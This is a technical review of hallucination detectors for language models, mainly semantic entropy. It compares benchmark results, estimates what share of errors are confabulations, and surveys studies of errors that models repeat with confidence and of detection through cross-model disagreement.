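| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| LN-Entropy | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Self-evaluation | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Perplexity | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| SelfCheckGPT-NLI | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
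| SAPLMA | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.73 |

LN-Entropy averages the negative log-likelihoods of the samples and is close to naive entropy. Self-evaluation prompts the model to judge whether its answer is correct, much like P(True) but without the sampled answers or solved examples. SelfCheckGPT-NLI measures how strongly the samples contradict the main answer. SAPLMA is a classifier trained on hidden states and graded answers.

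Semantic entropy ranked 13th of 17 detectors with Llama 3.2 3B, 15th with Qwen3 8B and 16th with the other two models, counting the two variants of SelfCheckGPT separately. Using a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, didn't help. Semantic entropy averaged 0.62 on the seven datasets that Li and colleagues tried with it, compared with 0.74 for self-evaluation.

These results almost completely reverse the 2024 ranking. Semantic entropy had beaten naive entropy by 0.10 and P(True) by 0.09, but here it lost to their nearest equivalents with all four models. SAPLMA's success also supports the suspicion that embedding regression, the supervised baseline in the *Nature* paper, was weaker than it needed to be. But SAPLMA was trained and tested on questions from the same dataset, so OpenHalDet's results don't contradict the 2024 argument that supervised detectors have trouble with unfamiliar material.

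The detector that the benchmark lists as a semantic entropy probe is actually a classifier trained on labels of right and wrong answers, according to the detailed appendix. A summary table instead describes it as trained on semantic entropy. Because of how it was trained, its average scores, between 0.62 and 0.78, are not evidence about Kossen and colleagues' method.

None of the AUROCs is below 0.50, although with so many weak detectors, some should have fallen just below it by chance. Li and colleagues mention a common rule for the direction of each score, and they may have reversed any detector that did worse than guessing. If so, the AUROCs close to 0.50 are slightly too high, both for semantic entropy and for the other detectors.

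Scores on individual datasets can also be very noisy. Every score for Qwen3 8B on HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers combine facts from several documents, is a multiple of 1/128. That pattern would arise from just 64 pairs of right and wrong answers, with half credit for ties. A test that small could easily rank the detectors wrongly, though an average over 17 datasets is much less noisy.

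### Why the results disagree

The most obvious possible cause is the entailment model. Li and colleagues had to replace DeBERTa with RoBERTa, an older model trained for the same kind of judgment, because DeBERTa wouldn't run in their software. Another possibility is that semantic entropy works less well on newer models.

Neither explanation is sufficient. OpenHalDet and the Spotify study both report results for Llama 3.2 3B with five samples. The table compares these results, using the Spotify study's version of semantic entropy that seems closest to OpenHalDet's.

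| Dataset | Detector | Spotify study | OpenHalDet |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Semantic entropy | 0.763 | 0.791 |
| | Likelihood or perplexity | 0.614 | 0.831 |
| | P(True) or self-evaluation | 0.710 | 0.762 |
| SQuAD | Semantic entropy | 0.667 | 0.637 |
| | Likelihood or perplexity | 0.610 | 0.708 |
| | P(True) or self-evaluation | 0.555 | 0.754 |
| SVAMP | Semantic entropy | 0.850 | 0.530 |
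| | Likelihood or perplexity | 0.647 | 0.648 |
| | P(True) or self-evaluation | 0.414 | 0.797 |

On TriviaQA, semantic entropy did as well with RoBERTa as it had with DeBERTa. It did slightly worse on SQuAD, but OpenHalDet uses a version with unanswerable questions and shows the model the passages, and the 2024 experiments did neither. The largest drop was on SVAMP, from 0.850 in the 2024 experiments to 0.530 in OpenHalDet, with the same model and number of samples.

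For the SVAMP questions, the model writes out its reasoning in OpenHalDet, while F1 grading in the Spotify study implies short answers. Two short answers of "9" are easy to match, but two worked solutions that both end in 9 may take different steps or describe them differently, so that neither entails the other. A strict entailment test can then put all five solutions in separate clusters even when they all reach the same result.

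The same thing seems to have happened on GSM8K, a harder set of arithmetic problems that also requires worked solutions. Semantic entropy scored between 0.50 and 0.55 with all four models. Lexical similarity, a crude measure of how much the samples' wording overlaps, scored between 0.66 and 0.72 on the same samples. So the samples contained useful information about errors that the clustering or the entropy calculation lost.

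Long answers can also distort semantic entropy. OpenHalDet weights each sample by its likelihood, and Li and colleagues don't describe averaging it per token first. If they used totals, a few unlikely words could leave a long answer with almost no weight. Suppose five solutions have total log-probabilities of −20, −23, −26, −30 and −31. The most likely one gets 95% of the weight, and the entropy is only 0.21 even if all five differ in meaning. The discrete version would give ln 5, or 1.61. In the Spotify results, where answers were short, leaving out the per-token average lowered semantic entropy's mean AUROC from 0.77 to 0.74 with five samples.

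Multiple-choice questions are hard for an entailment model, which can't infer much from replies of "B" and "C". For SelfCheckGPT-NLI, Li and colleagues replaced these letters with the text of the options. They don't mention doing this for semantic entropy.

Answer format doesn't explain everything, because semantic entropy also lost its lead on TriviaQA, where its own score held up but other methods scored higher. Perplexity scored 0.831 in OpenHalDet, while the likelihood baseline in the Spotify study scored only 0.614. Unlike that baseline, perplexity averages over tokens, and the two studies also used different prompts and graders. F1 grading and model judges can rank detectors differently, but these results can't separate the effect of grading from the effects of the other differences.

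SelfCheckGPT-NLI did even better on TriviaQA, scoring between 0.83 and 0.92 across the four models, compared with 0.71 to 0.79 for semantic entropy. It used the same samples and the same RoBERTa model, which is further evidence that RoBERTa alone didn't cause semantic entropy's lower scores. Unlike semantic entropy, it scores the specific answer being tested. It also checks for contradictions, so a sample that only adds or omits a detail doesn't necessarily count against the answer.

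The 2024 ranking has therefore held up best in later tests that stayed closest to the original set-up, with short answers to questions that have one expected reply. Even there, semantic entropy's lead over P(True) was small for the most capable model in the Spotify study, and better versions of the simple baselines may erase it. The much larger failure on reasoning tasks most likely came from applying an equivalence test designed for brief answers to long worked solutions. Rerunning the SVAMP test with the same five solutions, but clustering only their final numbers, would be an easy way to check this.

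## How much of the error in the 2024 experiments was confabulation

In the *Nature* paper, Farquhar and colleagues conclude that confabulations are "a principal category of errors for actual generations" in the models they tested. They give no percentage, and elsewhere in the paper they describe confabulations more modestly as "a notable fraction of model mistakes". The share matters in practice because it limits how many of the errors a detector that finds only confabulations can catch.

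### The argument

The researchers graded answers only as right or wrong, so they had to infer the importance of confabulations from the detectors' scores. Their argument has five steps:

1. The experiments tested how well each detector separated right answers from wrong answers of every kind.
2. Semantic entropy can find only arbitrary errors.
3. Embedding regression learns from graded examples, so it can find other kinds of error as well.
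4. Semantic entropy still had the higher AUROC, 0.790 against 0.687.
5. Arbitrary errors must therefore make up a large part of the total.

The conclusion follows only if embedding regression was reasonably good at finding both arbitrary and repeated errors. If it was poor at both, semantic entropy could have outperformed it even if confabulations were a minority of errors.

### What a score of 0.79 implies

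AUROC compares randomly chosen pairs of right and wrong answers. If a share $f$ of the wrong answers are confabulations, the wrong answer in a pair is a confabulation with probability $f$. The total AUROC is therefore a weighted average of $a$, the AUROC on confabulations, and $b$, the AUROC on other errors:

$$\text{AUROC} = f a + (1-f)\,b$$

Solving for the share gives

$$f = \frac{\text{AUROC} - b}{a - b}$$

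The next table applies this formula to semantic entropy's average of 0.79. These calculations are not in the *Nature* paper, which doesn't report $a$ or $b$.

| AUROC on confabulations ($a$) | AUROC on other errors ($b$) | Implied share of confabulations |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 58% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | about 73% |
| 1.0 | 0.6 | about 48% |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 78% |

Confabulations could be just under half of the errors or more than three quarters, so the score alone doesn't fix the share.

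It does set a minimum for a broader group of errors, those where the samples varied in meaning. If all ten samples land in one meaning cluster, the entropy is zero, the lowest possible score. A wrong answer with that score can tie with a right answer but can't rank above it, so $b$ is at most 0.5 for these errors. Since $a$ can't exceed 1, at least 58% of the wrong answers, averaged over the 30 combinations of model and dataset, must have had samples in more than one cluster.

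This is fairly good evidence for the paper's conclusion, and it doesn't depend on embedding regression. But samples can fall into several clusters without the model confabulating, for example if the clustering split one meaning in two or the question was vague. If repeated errors were mistakenly split more often than right answers were, $b$ could rise above 0.5, as in the third row of the table. The calculation also depends on GPT-4's grades being correct.

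The 58% is an average of shares that gives each dataset equal weight, regardless of how many errors the models made on it. Kossen and colleagues report that LLaMA 2 Chat 70B, answering in sentences, got 85% of TriviaQA questions right but only 44% of SQuAD questions, so it made nearly four times as many errors on SQuAD. If confabulations made up a much larger share of the errors on one of these datasets, their share of all errors could be quite different from 58%.

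#### Estimates from newer models

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured semantic entropy separately on errors that a model consistently repeated when asked the same question again and errors that it didn't. They tested four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on questions from TriviaQA and SciQ, a science dataset. For each wrong answer, they drew 15 more samples at temperature 0.5. They counted the error as repeated if all the samples meant the same as the original answer, and as inconsistent otherwise.

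Semantic entropy's AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92 on the inconsistent errors, with an average of 0.88. On the repeated errors it was between 0.36 and 0.54, with an average of 0.46. (A value above 0.5 is possible if the labels and the entropy scores come from different samples.)

Using these averages as $a$ and $b$ for the 2024 experiments would put the share of confabulations at about 78%. Using each of the eight pairs of results separately gives shares from 67% to 93%. These estimates are rough because the models and most of the questions were different. Tan and colleagues also used a lower temperature, which makes answers more uniform, so some errors they labelled as repeated might have varied at the temperature of 1 used in 2024.

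These figures are also somewhat circular. Tan and colleagues labelled errors by whether the samples agreed in meaning, which is what semantic entropy measures. The labelling method is therefore partly responsible for a high score on inconsistent errors and a low one on repeated errors.

### Why the authors call their results a lower bound

Farquhar and colleagues describe their scores as a lower bound on how well semantic entropy detects confabulations. They reason that the tests include errors the method was never meant to find, which lower the score. If 70% of the errors were confabulations and semantic entropy did no better than guessing on the rest, its AUROC on confabulations would be 0.91.

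The claim holds as long as semantic entropy is worse at finding other errors than at finding confabulations, which is very likely. Lucky guesses also support it. If a model's samples split six to four between a right and a wrong answer, its low-temperature answer will often be the right one. The test then counts the high entropy as a false alarm, even though the entropy correctly shows that the model could easily have given the wrong answer. However, grading mistakes that matched the clustering mistakes could raise the measured score, which might then not be a lower bound.

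There is a trade-off between this claim and the claim that confabulations are a principal category, because for a fixed overall score of 0.79, the better semantic entropy is at detecting confabulations, the smaller their share of the errors must be. If it were at chance on all other errors, confabulations would make up 58% of errors if it detected them perfectly, and all of them if it scored only 0.79 on them.

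### Whether embedding regression was a fair test

Semantic entropy's win over embedding regression reveals little about what share of the errors were confabulations, because embedding regression is a weak baseline. By the same formula, if semantic entropy is perfect on confabulations and at chance on other errors, it beats embedding regression's score of 0.687 whenever confabulations are more than 37% of the errors. Beating a baseline that scored 0.85 would require more than 70%. Semantic entropy's own score reveals more about the share than this win does.

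The baseline was probably weak, since 400 training examples are few for a hidden state of thousands of numbers, but more data alone may not have fixed it. Kossen and colleagues trained their correctness classifiers on 1,000 examples for sentence-length answers and 2,000 for short ones, and combined five neighbouring layers that had performed well. For sentence-length answers, the classifiers still did worse than semantic entropy with ten samples, even on familiar datasets. This result supports Farquhar and colleagues' ranking, though it comes from the same research group.

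The position of the hidden state seems to matter more. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained logistic regressions on 10,000 TriviaQA questions. They compared the hidden state at the end of a response with the one at the words that contain the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For Mistral 7B Instruct, the classifier's AUROC was 0.71 at the last token and 0.85 at the answer. On a set of maths problems, using the answer tokens instead of the last token raised it from 0.74 to 0.92.

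The score of 0.71 is close to the 0.687 that embedding regression averaged in 2024, even though Orgad and colleagues used 25 times as many examples and chose the best layer. Moving to the answer helped less for Llama 3 8B Instruct, raising the score on TriviaQA from 0.81 to 0.83, so the 2024 baseline might not have improved equally for every model. It also requires finding the answer within the response, and when simple text matching failed, Orgad and colleagues usually used another language model to do this.

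Orgad and colleagues didn't test semantic entropy, but other researchers have compared it directly with trained classifiers:

- Tan and colleagues found that a small neural network reading hidden states beat semantic entropy on repeated errors in all eight combinations of model and dataset, scoring between 0.75 and 0.86. It also won on inconsistent errors in six of the eight.
- *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) reports AUROCs above 0.85 for simple linear classifiers on long answers, where semantic entropy scored about 0.72 on one dataset.
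- *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) found the opposite on BioASQ, where semantic entropy averaged 0.76 and two classifiers reading hidden states averaged 0.72.

These results confirm that classifiers can find errors that semantic entropy misses, as Farquhar and colleagues assumed, but also that the ranking depends heavily on how researchers build the classifier. In the tests by Tan and colleagues, the classifier averaged 0.91 on inconsistent errors and semantic entropy 0.88. By the weighted-average formula, that classifier would score higher than semantic entropy even on a test where every error was a confabulation. The ranking therefore doesn't show how common confabulations were, even when semantic entropy outscores a weaker classifier.

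### How the questions affected the share

Even an exact count of confabulations would apply only to the errors these questions produced. Farquhar and colleagues chose the questions to study confabulation, which is sensible for testing a detector, but it makes the results a poor basis for estimating how common confabulations are in ordinary use.

Farquhar and colleagues withheld the source passages partly to "induce confabulations". When Kossen and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B the passages for TriviaQA, its errors fell from 74 to 22 per 100 questions. There's no reason to expect the remaining errors to have the same mix of causes as those made without the passages.

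Suppose 58 of the original 74 errors were confabulations and 16 were repeated. If the passages corrected 50 of the confabulations but only two of the repeated errors, eight confabulations and 14 repeated errors would remain. The share of confabulations would fall from 78% to 36% for the same model and questions.

This breakdown is made up, and passages could also correct misconceptions that the model would otherwise repeat. The reported fall in average entropy doesn't show which kind of error the passages removed, because the average includes all the questions that the model now gets right. But a passage mainly supplies missing facts, so it probably removes more errors caused by ignorance than by misreading or faulty reasoning.

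Other details of a test can change the number of errors just as much. Kossen and colleagues' table of accuracies lists Llama 2 7B at 65% on TriviaQA without passages, which would mean 35 errors per 100 questions instead of 74. They don't explain the difference, which may come from the prompt.

Farquhar and colleagues also left out the unanswerable questions in the newer version of SQuAD. They explain that people wrote these to induce mistakes, so the questions "do not in practice cause confabulations to occur". The passage for such a question typically contains a plausible but wrong answer, which a model could give in every sample. Leaving these questions out removed a source of errors that semantic entropy can't detect. People don't typically ask chatbots trick questions, but false assumptions and misleading context do come up in normal use.

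Including SVAMP probably lowered confabulation's share of the errors, since arithmetic problems can produce systematic reasoning errors. On balance, though, the experimental choices seem to have raised that share. The evidence supports calling confabulation a principal category of error when the models of 2023 answered factual questions from memory, but the experiments don't show that this is true of "actual generations" in general.

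### Refusing uncertain questions did raise accuracy

Farquhar and colleagues' results on refusing questions make a better argument than the comparison with embedding regression. When the models refused the questions with the highest semantic entropy, their accuracy on the rest improved. That couldn't have happened if nearly all the errors had been wrong answers the models gave consistently, because the refusals would then have removed mostly right answers.

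Accuracy after refusal also gives a minimum for the number of errors with high entropy. For example, if a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, and refusing the 20 with the highest entropy raises its accuracy to 70%, then it got 56 of the remaining 80 right and 24 wrong. The refused questions therefore included 16 of the original 40 errors and four right answers, so at least 40% of the errors had high entropy.

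The supplement to the *Nature* paper gives accuracies at several thresholds, so a reader could repeat this calculation with the real figures. The result would still include errors where the question was vague or the clustering was wrong. That hardly matters to someone deciding whether to deploy the method, since withholding a wrong answer is useful whatever caused the error, but it matters more for the scientific claim about why models fail.

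### What labelling the errors would require

Counting confabulations directly would need a rule for how much an answer must vary before an error is arbitrary. The 2024 definition requires only that the answer be sensitive to irrelevant details, and it doesn't specify whether one different answer in 30 is enough.

Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question at temperature 1. They recorded the number of different answers and how often the right answer and the most common wrong answer appeared. The table shows three of their examples from Mistral 7B Instruct. The entropies are calculated from their counts and don't appear in their paper.

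| Question, in brief | Sampled answers | Entropy (nats) | Label from Orgad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000? | Caerleon 29 times, Blaenavon (right) once | 0.15 | Consistently incorrect |
| Which letter appears in no US state's name? | Q (right) 15 times, X 15 times | 0.69 | Two competing answers |
| Who wrote the 2013 novel *The Kill List*? | 22 different names, including Frederick Forsyth (right) once | about 3.0 | Many different answers |

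*The Kill List* is a clear case of confabulation, and the letter question fits the definition whenever the model answers X. The Welsh town is harder to classify. Orgad and colleagues call an error consistent if the same wrong answer makes up at least half of the samples. Under Tan and colleagues' rule, a single "Blaenavon" would make the error inconsistent. With a 1 in 30 chance of "Blaenavon" each time, ten samples would all be "Caerleon" about 71% of the time, and semantic entropy would be zero in those cases.

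It would therefore be better to publish the counts, the temperature and the number of samples than a single label, so that readers can apply their own threshold. Orgad and colleagues let their categories overlap, because a model can give one wrong answer in half its samples and more than ten different answers in the rest.

Counting answers wouldn't be enough to identify the cause of an error. People would need to check the meaning clusters, at least for a sample of questions, and mark questions that have more than one defensible answer. Researchers could reword each question as well as change the seed, since wording can also be an irrelevant detail. They could then test the claim that confabulations come from a lack of knowledge by supplying the missing facts and seeing whether the error disappears. It would also help to record whether any of these changes produces the right answer, because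 Kim and colleagues classify errors on that basis.

Farquhar and colleagues could have made a partial count without generating new answers, because they already had a grade and ten clustered samples for every question. The main text doesn't report how many wrong answers had all ten samples in one cluster. That number would replace the 58% minimum with an actual figure for each model and dataset.

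## Errors that a model repeats with confidence

Semantic entropy can't detect an error that a model makes in every sample, as Farquhar acknowledged in the University of Oxford press release on the *Nature* paper. He also warned there that AI is most dangerous when its bad behaviour is "confident and systematic". Other researchers have since tried to measure how common such errors are and to find ways to detect them.

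### Repeated errors and model size

Tan and colleagues count an error as repeated only if all 15 extra samples match the original answer. An error that a model makes in 95% of samples has only a 46% chance (0.95^15) of meeting this rule. The count therefore leaves out many errors that a user would see almost every time.

Besides testing detectors, the paper counts the errors nine models made on TriviaQA and SciQ. Five were Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and four were Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion. The larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of repeated errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. The paper plots these counts but doesn't state what share of all errors were repeated.

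If the trend holds, semantic entropy should get worse at finding errors as models improve. Suppose a small model makes 40 inconsistent and 10 repeated errors per 100 questions, and a larger model makes 10 of each. With Tan and colleagues' average AUROCs of 0.88 for inconsistent errors and 0.46 for repeated ones, the overall AUROC would be about 0.80 for the small model and 0.67 for the larger one. The larger model would still be much safer to use, because it makes 20 errors instead of 50.

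Mistakes in the reference answers probably aren't the main cause of the flat trend, although they could produce one. A right answer marked against a wrong reference looks like a repeated error, and making the model larger doesn't remove it. But Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B had a repeated error. If most of those errors were right answers with bad references, the two models should have agreed much more often.

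The sampling temperature is harder to dismiss. If a model chooses between two one-token answers and gives the wrong one a probability of 0.8 at temperature 1, the chance that all 15 samples are wrong is under 4%. Tan and colleagues sampled at temperature 0.5, which would raise the probability of the wrong answer to 0.94 and the chance of 15 wrong samples to about 40%. If larger models favour their top answer more strongly, some of their errors may have been counted as repeated rather than inconsistent, even though the model could still give a different answer.

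#### How other detectors compare

Every detector in the study did worse on repeated errors than on inconsistent ones. The table shows AUROCs averaged over the eight combinations of model and dataset.

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Repeated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Average token probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Hidden-state classifier, trained on the other dataset | 0.89 | 0.75 |
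| Hidden-state classifier, trained on the same dataset | 0.91 | 0.81 |

When a model repeats its errors, semantic entropy can have an AUROC below 0.5 because right answers sometimes vary. Suppose every repeated error and 80% of the right answers have an entropy of zero. Each repeated error then ties with those right answers and ranks as safer than the other 20%. A tie counts as half, so the AUROC is half of 0.8, or 0.40. A user who relied on the score would trust the repeated errors slightly more than the right answers.

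P(True) did better here even though this version didn't show the model its earlier samples, but its AUROC of 0.66 is still poor. Asking the model whether its answer is true evidently reveals some information that resampling doesn't, so a system could reasonably use both.

### Wrong answers to questions the model can answer

A model may repeat an error because it learned something false, but it can also give a confident wrong answer to a question it normally gets right. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) call this second kind of error CHOKE, for "certain hallucinations overriding known evidence".

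1. The model answers a question six times, once by choosing the likeliest tokens and five times at temperature 0.5. The researchers keep the question only if all six answers match the reference exactly.
2. The researchers add an introduction before the question and look for cases where the model now answers wrongly.
3. They measure the model's certainty in the wrong answer and check whether it is above a threshold.

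One introduction is a request for help with a school project, written in a child's voice. The other describes two students, Alice and Bob, taking a hard test, and includes deliberate spelling mistakes. It calls Alice the smarter student and then has the model answer as Bob, so a model could give wrong answers because they fit the character.

Simhi and colleagues tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, along with the base version of Gemma 2 27B. Instruction-tuned models have been trained further to follow requests. The researchers took questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and measured certainty by the probability of the first answer token, the difference between that probability and the second most likely token's, and semantic entropy.

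The introductions caused the six smaller models to make errors on about 2% to 20% of the questions they had previously answered correctly. Between 10% and 40% of these errors were above the certainty threshold, so high-certainty errors affected at most about 8% of those questions, and usually far fewer.

The 10% to 40% range doesn't show on its own that these errors are a distinct type. The researchers set each threshold where it best separates equal numbers of right and wrong answers, and an imperfect measure will miss some errors at that threshold. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow normal curves with the same spread, a detector with an AUROC of 0.79 would miss 28% of the errors, which is within that range.

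The better evidence is that the same questions tended to produce high-certainty errors under both introductions. When certainty was measured by semantic entropy, 7% to 27% of the questions that produced such errors under at least one introduction did so under both, compared with 3% to 11% for random groups of errors. In a comparison based on token probability, low-certainty errors also overlapped more than chance, but less than high-certainty errors did. So high-certainty errors are somewhat stable, but most still depend on the introduction.

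This dependence on the introduction is a problem for the 2024 definition, because a remark about a school project is arguably as irrelevant as the random seed. Some of these errors could therefore count as confabulations, but semantic entropy misses them because the method varies only the seed. Kim and colleagues instead classify errors by rephrasing the question.

Some of the reported errors may not be errors. The paper prints six examples from Natural Questions, and at least two of the answers marked wrong are defensible. One question asks for the measure of the number of different species in an area. The reference answer is "biodiversity", but Gemma's answer, "species richness", is the standard term. Another asks who played the mother in *Lost in Space*. The reference answer is June Lockhart, from the 1960s series, while the model answered Molly Parker, who played the role in the 2018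 remake.

A more convincing example is Mistral's instruction-tuned version naming J. K. Rowling as the publisher of a Harry Potter novel, with a token probability of 0.99 and a semantic entropy of zero. Six chosen examples can't show how often the reference answers are wrong or incomplete. But a model is likely to be certain of a correct answer that the reference excludes, so marking such answers wrong would inflate the share of errors made with high certainty.

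The paper also leaves unclear which version of semantic entropy the study tested. It prints a formula that averages equally over the clusters. If the cluster probabilities add up to one, that formula gives either zero or at least ln 2 (about 0.69), but two of the printed examples score 0.14 and 0.23. The researchers probably used the probability-weighted version from the code they adapted.

#### Knowledge and certainty are separate

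*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with several of the same researchers, sorts errors by whether the model had the right knowledge and how certain it was. To check the first distinction, the researchers steered the models towards factual answers by altering their hidden states during generation. This removed up to 22% of the errors on questions where a model had shown the right knowledge, but less than 8% where it hadn't, which is good evidence that the distinction is real.

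In this study, the share of high-certainty errors that models made despite knowing the correct answer ranged from 9% to 43%. A classifier the researchers trained specifically to detect and reduce these errors did only 1% to 5% better than general methods, which suggests that they are hard to catch even with a specialized detector.

*HACK* also includes errors that a model makes with low certainty even though it has the right knowledge. Semantic entropy could detect many of these, but they don't fit the *Nature* paper's description of confabulations as the result of missing knowledge. High entropy can therefore indicate that an answer is unstable without explaining why it is wrong.

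### Instruction tuning and reasoning

Instruction tuning seems to make models more confident in their mistakes. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, about 20% of errors with the child introduction had a first-token probability of at least 0.5 for base Mistral and at least 0.9 for the instruction-tuned version. Simhi and colleagues found similar patterns for Llama and Gemma. Model size made less difference. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma was about as certain of its errors as the smaller one, or slightly more so.

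*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports that more than 68% of a group of confident errors by instruction-tuned models persisted through ten resamplings. Among answers with an average probability of at least 0.95, agreement between samples separated right from wrong with an AUROC of only 0.535 for Mistral 7B and 0.516 for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. These figures are weak evidence about errors in general, because selecting only confident answers removes most of the variation that a sampling method needs and so is expected to produce a score near chance. The entropy of the model's final-layer token predictions did better on the same answers, with AUROCs of 0.686 and 0.732.

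Reasoning may have a similar effect. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared Qwen3 models of 8 and 32 billion parameters with and without their reasoning mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering. The weights are the same in both modes, so differences in training can't explain the results. Each model answered every problem eight times, on three mathematics benchmarks and two multiple-choice ones.

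Althoubi measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem were identical. If a problem has $n$ wrong answers, and $n_a$ of them give the particular answer $a$, this collision index is

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

For example, if six of the eight answers are wrong, with four giving 12 and two giving 15, the index is (12 + 2)/30, or 0.47. It would be 1 if all six wrong answers were the same and 0 if they were all different.

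Turning reasoning on raised the average index in all ten comparisons, with a median increase of 0.13. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the index rose from 0.38 to 0.51 for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.30 to 0.49 for the larger one. The models get different problems wrong with reasoning on than with it off, so Althoubi also repeated the comparison using only problems with at least two errors in each mode. The index still rose in all nine comparisons with enough data. The intervals for individual comparisons were wide and several included zero, so the consistent direction is stronger evidence than the size of any single increase.

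Reasoning also made the models wrong less often. The share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. Users therefore see fewer errors, but the errors that remain are more uniform. The effect on semantic entropy is uncertain because the collision index covers only wrong answers, whereas entropy also depends on how many samples are right. With reasoning on, wrong answers to MATH-500 problems still differed about half the time, so a detector based on disagreement would still have some disagreement to detect.

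Multiple-choice tests are less favourable for such a detector. Althoubi cites a 2026 study by Ding in which GPT-4.1 was wrong 48% of the time on difficult science questions where more than 80% of its samples agreed. Shuffling the options lowered the accuracy of the majority answer from 50% to 29%, so part of the agreement came from the position of the options rather than their content. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because students on a graduate course ran the tests and didn't record which version of the model they used.

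### Comparing answers from different models

If different models repeat different errors, a second model could detect some of the errors that resampling misses. The 9.6% overlap between Qwen2.5 14B and Llama 3.1 70B is encouraging, but it probably overstates the benefit of checking one model with another of the same size. The much larger Llama model would have answered many of the questions correctly, which lowers the overlap.

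Tan and colleagues turned this idea into a detector. A second model processes the question and the first model's answer, and a classifier uses the second model's hidden states to predict whether the answer is right. The detector combines this prediction with one from another classifier, which uses the first model's hidden states. For repeated errors, adding the second model raised the average AUROC from 0.81 to 0.86 when the training and test questions came from the same dataset, and from 0.75 to 0.83 when they came from different datasets.

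The gain depended on which second model did the checking. For Qwen2.5 7B's repeated errors on SciQ, the detector scored 0.825 using only Qwen's own hidden states. The table shows the gain from adding each second model.

| Second model | AUROC using only the second model | AUROC using both models |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.813 | 0.836 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.813 | 0.845 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.869 | 0.869 |
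| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.874 | 0.879 |

With Qwen2.5 72B as the second model, the best combination gave no weight to the original model's hidden states. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from using a larger model, which may be able to answer more of the questions correctly. A developer with access to that model might prefer to use it to answer the questions instead. The gains from small second models are better evidence that a different perspective helps, but they were only 0.01 to 0.02.

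Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, use several models of similar size and compare only their text. Their method needs neither hidden states nor graded training examples. It calculates three quantities:

- The model's internal uncertainty is 1 minus the average similarity among its own answers.
- Its total uncertainty is 1 minus the average similarity between its answers and those of a group of models.
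- The difference between the two measures disagreement across models.

Suppose a model gives the same answer every time, so its internal uncertainty is zero. Suppose also, for simplicity, that two answers have a similarity of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. If only one of four other models gives that answer, the total uncertainty is 0.75. If three do, it is 0.25. Semantic entropy would be zero in both cases.

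Hamidieh and colleagues tested five models from different developers, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on ten tasks that included question answering, translation and summarization. Disagreement across models separated right from wrong answers best when the original model's own answers were consistent. This disagreement was significantly higher for wrong answers than for right ones even among the 5% of answers with the lowest internal uncertainty. Total uncertainty also gave better AUROCs than internal uncertainty when both used ten samples, with two from each of the five models for total uncertainty. The comparison used an older similarity measure from Lin and colleagues, so it doesn't directly show an advantage over semantic entropy.

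*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) proposes a check that takes less computation because it doesn't require generating more answers. It scores an answer by how improbable its words are according to a second model. An answer with a higher score is more likely to be wrong, but unusual phrasing could also raise the score.

These methods can all miss an error that the models share. If a misconception is common in training data, five models may repeat it as consistently as one. Disagreement is also hard to interpret when the models differ in ability, because a weaker model can contradict a stronger model's correct answer.

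### False claims that follow other false claims

In a long answer, one mistake may make later ones look more certain. *Reliability Scales Inversely*, a July 2026 preprint by Kushal Chakrabarti, tested this with Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The models wrote long answers to factual prompts, and Anthropic's Claude split the answers into claims and checked each one with web searches. Chakrabarti compared the first false claim in an answer with the false claims that came directly after another false claim.

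| Model | Mean entropy of first false claims | Mean entropy of following false claims | Number of first false claims | Number of following false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.365 | 0.264 | 763 | 4,588 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.296 | 0.204 | 737 | 2,754 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.306 | 0.203 | 708 | 2,110 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.255 | 0.167 | 650 | 1,448 |

Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on following claims than on first claims, and there were nearly four times as many following claims (10,900 against 2,858). The smallest model produced six following claims for each first claim, and the largest produced about two.

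#### The proposed mechanism

A language model chooses each token based on all the earlier text, including its own mistakes. Suppose its biography of Thomas Verrall, the imaginary botanist from the earlier example, wrongly says that he studied at McGill. The next sentence might name a Montreal professor as his teacher. Because that claim follows naturally from the first, the model may write it with little uncertainty even though both are false.

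Chakrabarti measured this by comparing each model's token probabilities with those of a larger model, which the preprint calls an oracle. For a possible next token $x$, the disagreement between model $M$ and oracle $O$ is

$$\delta(x) = \ln p_M(x) - \ln p_O(x)$$

The average squared disagreement, over the tokens that the model might choose, has two parts:

$$E[\delta^2] = (E[\delta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}[\delta]$$

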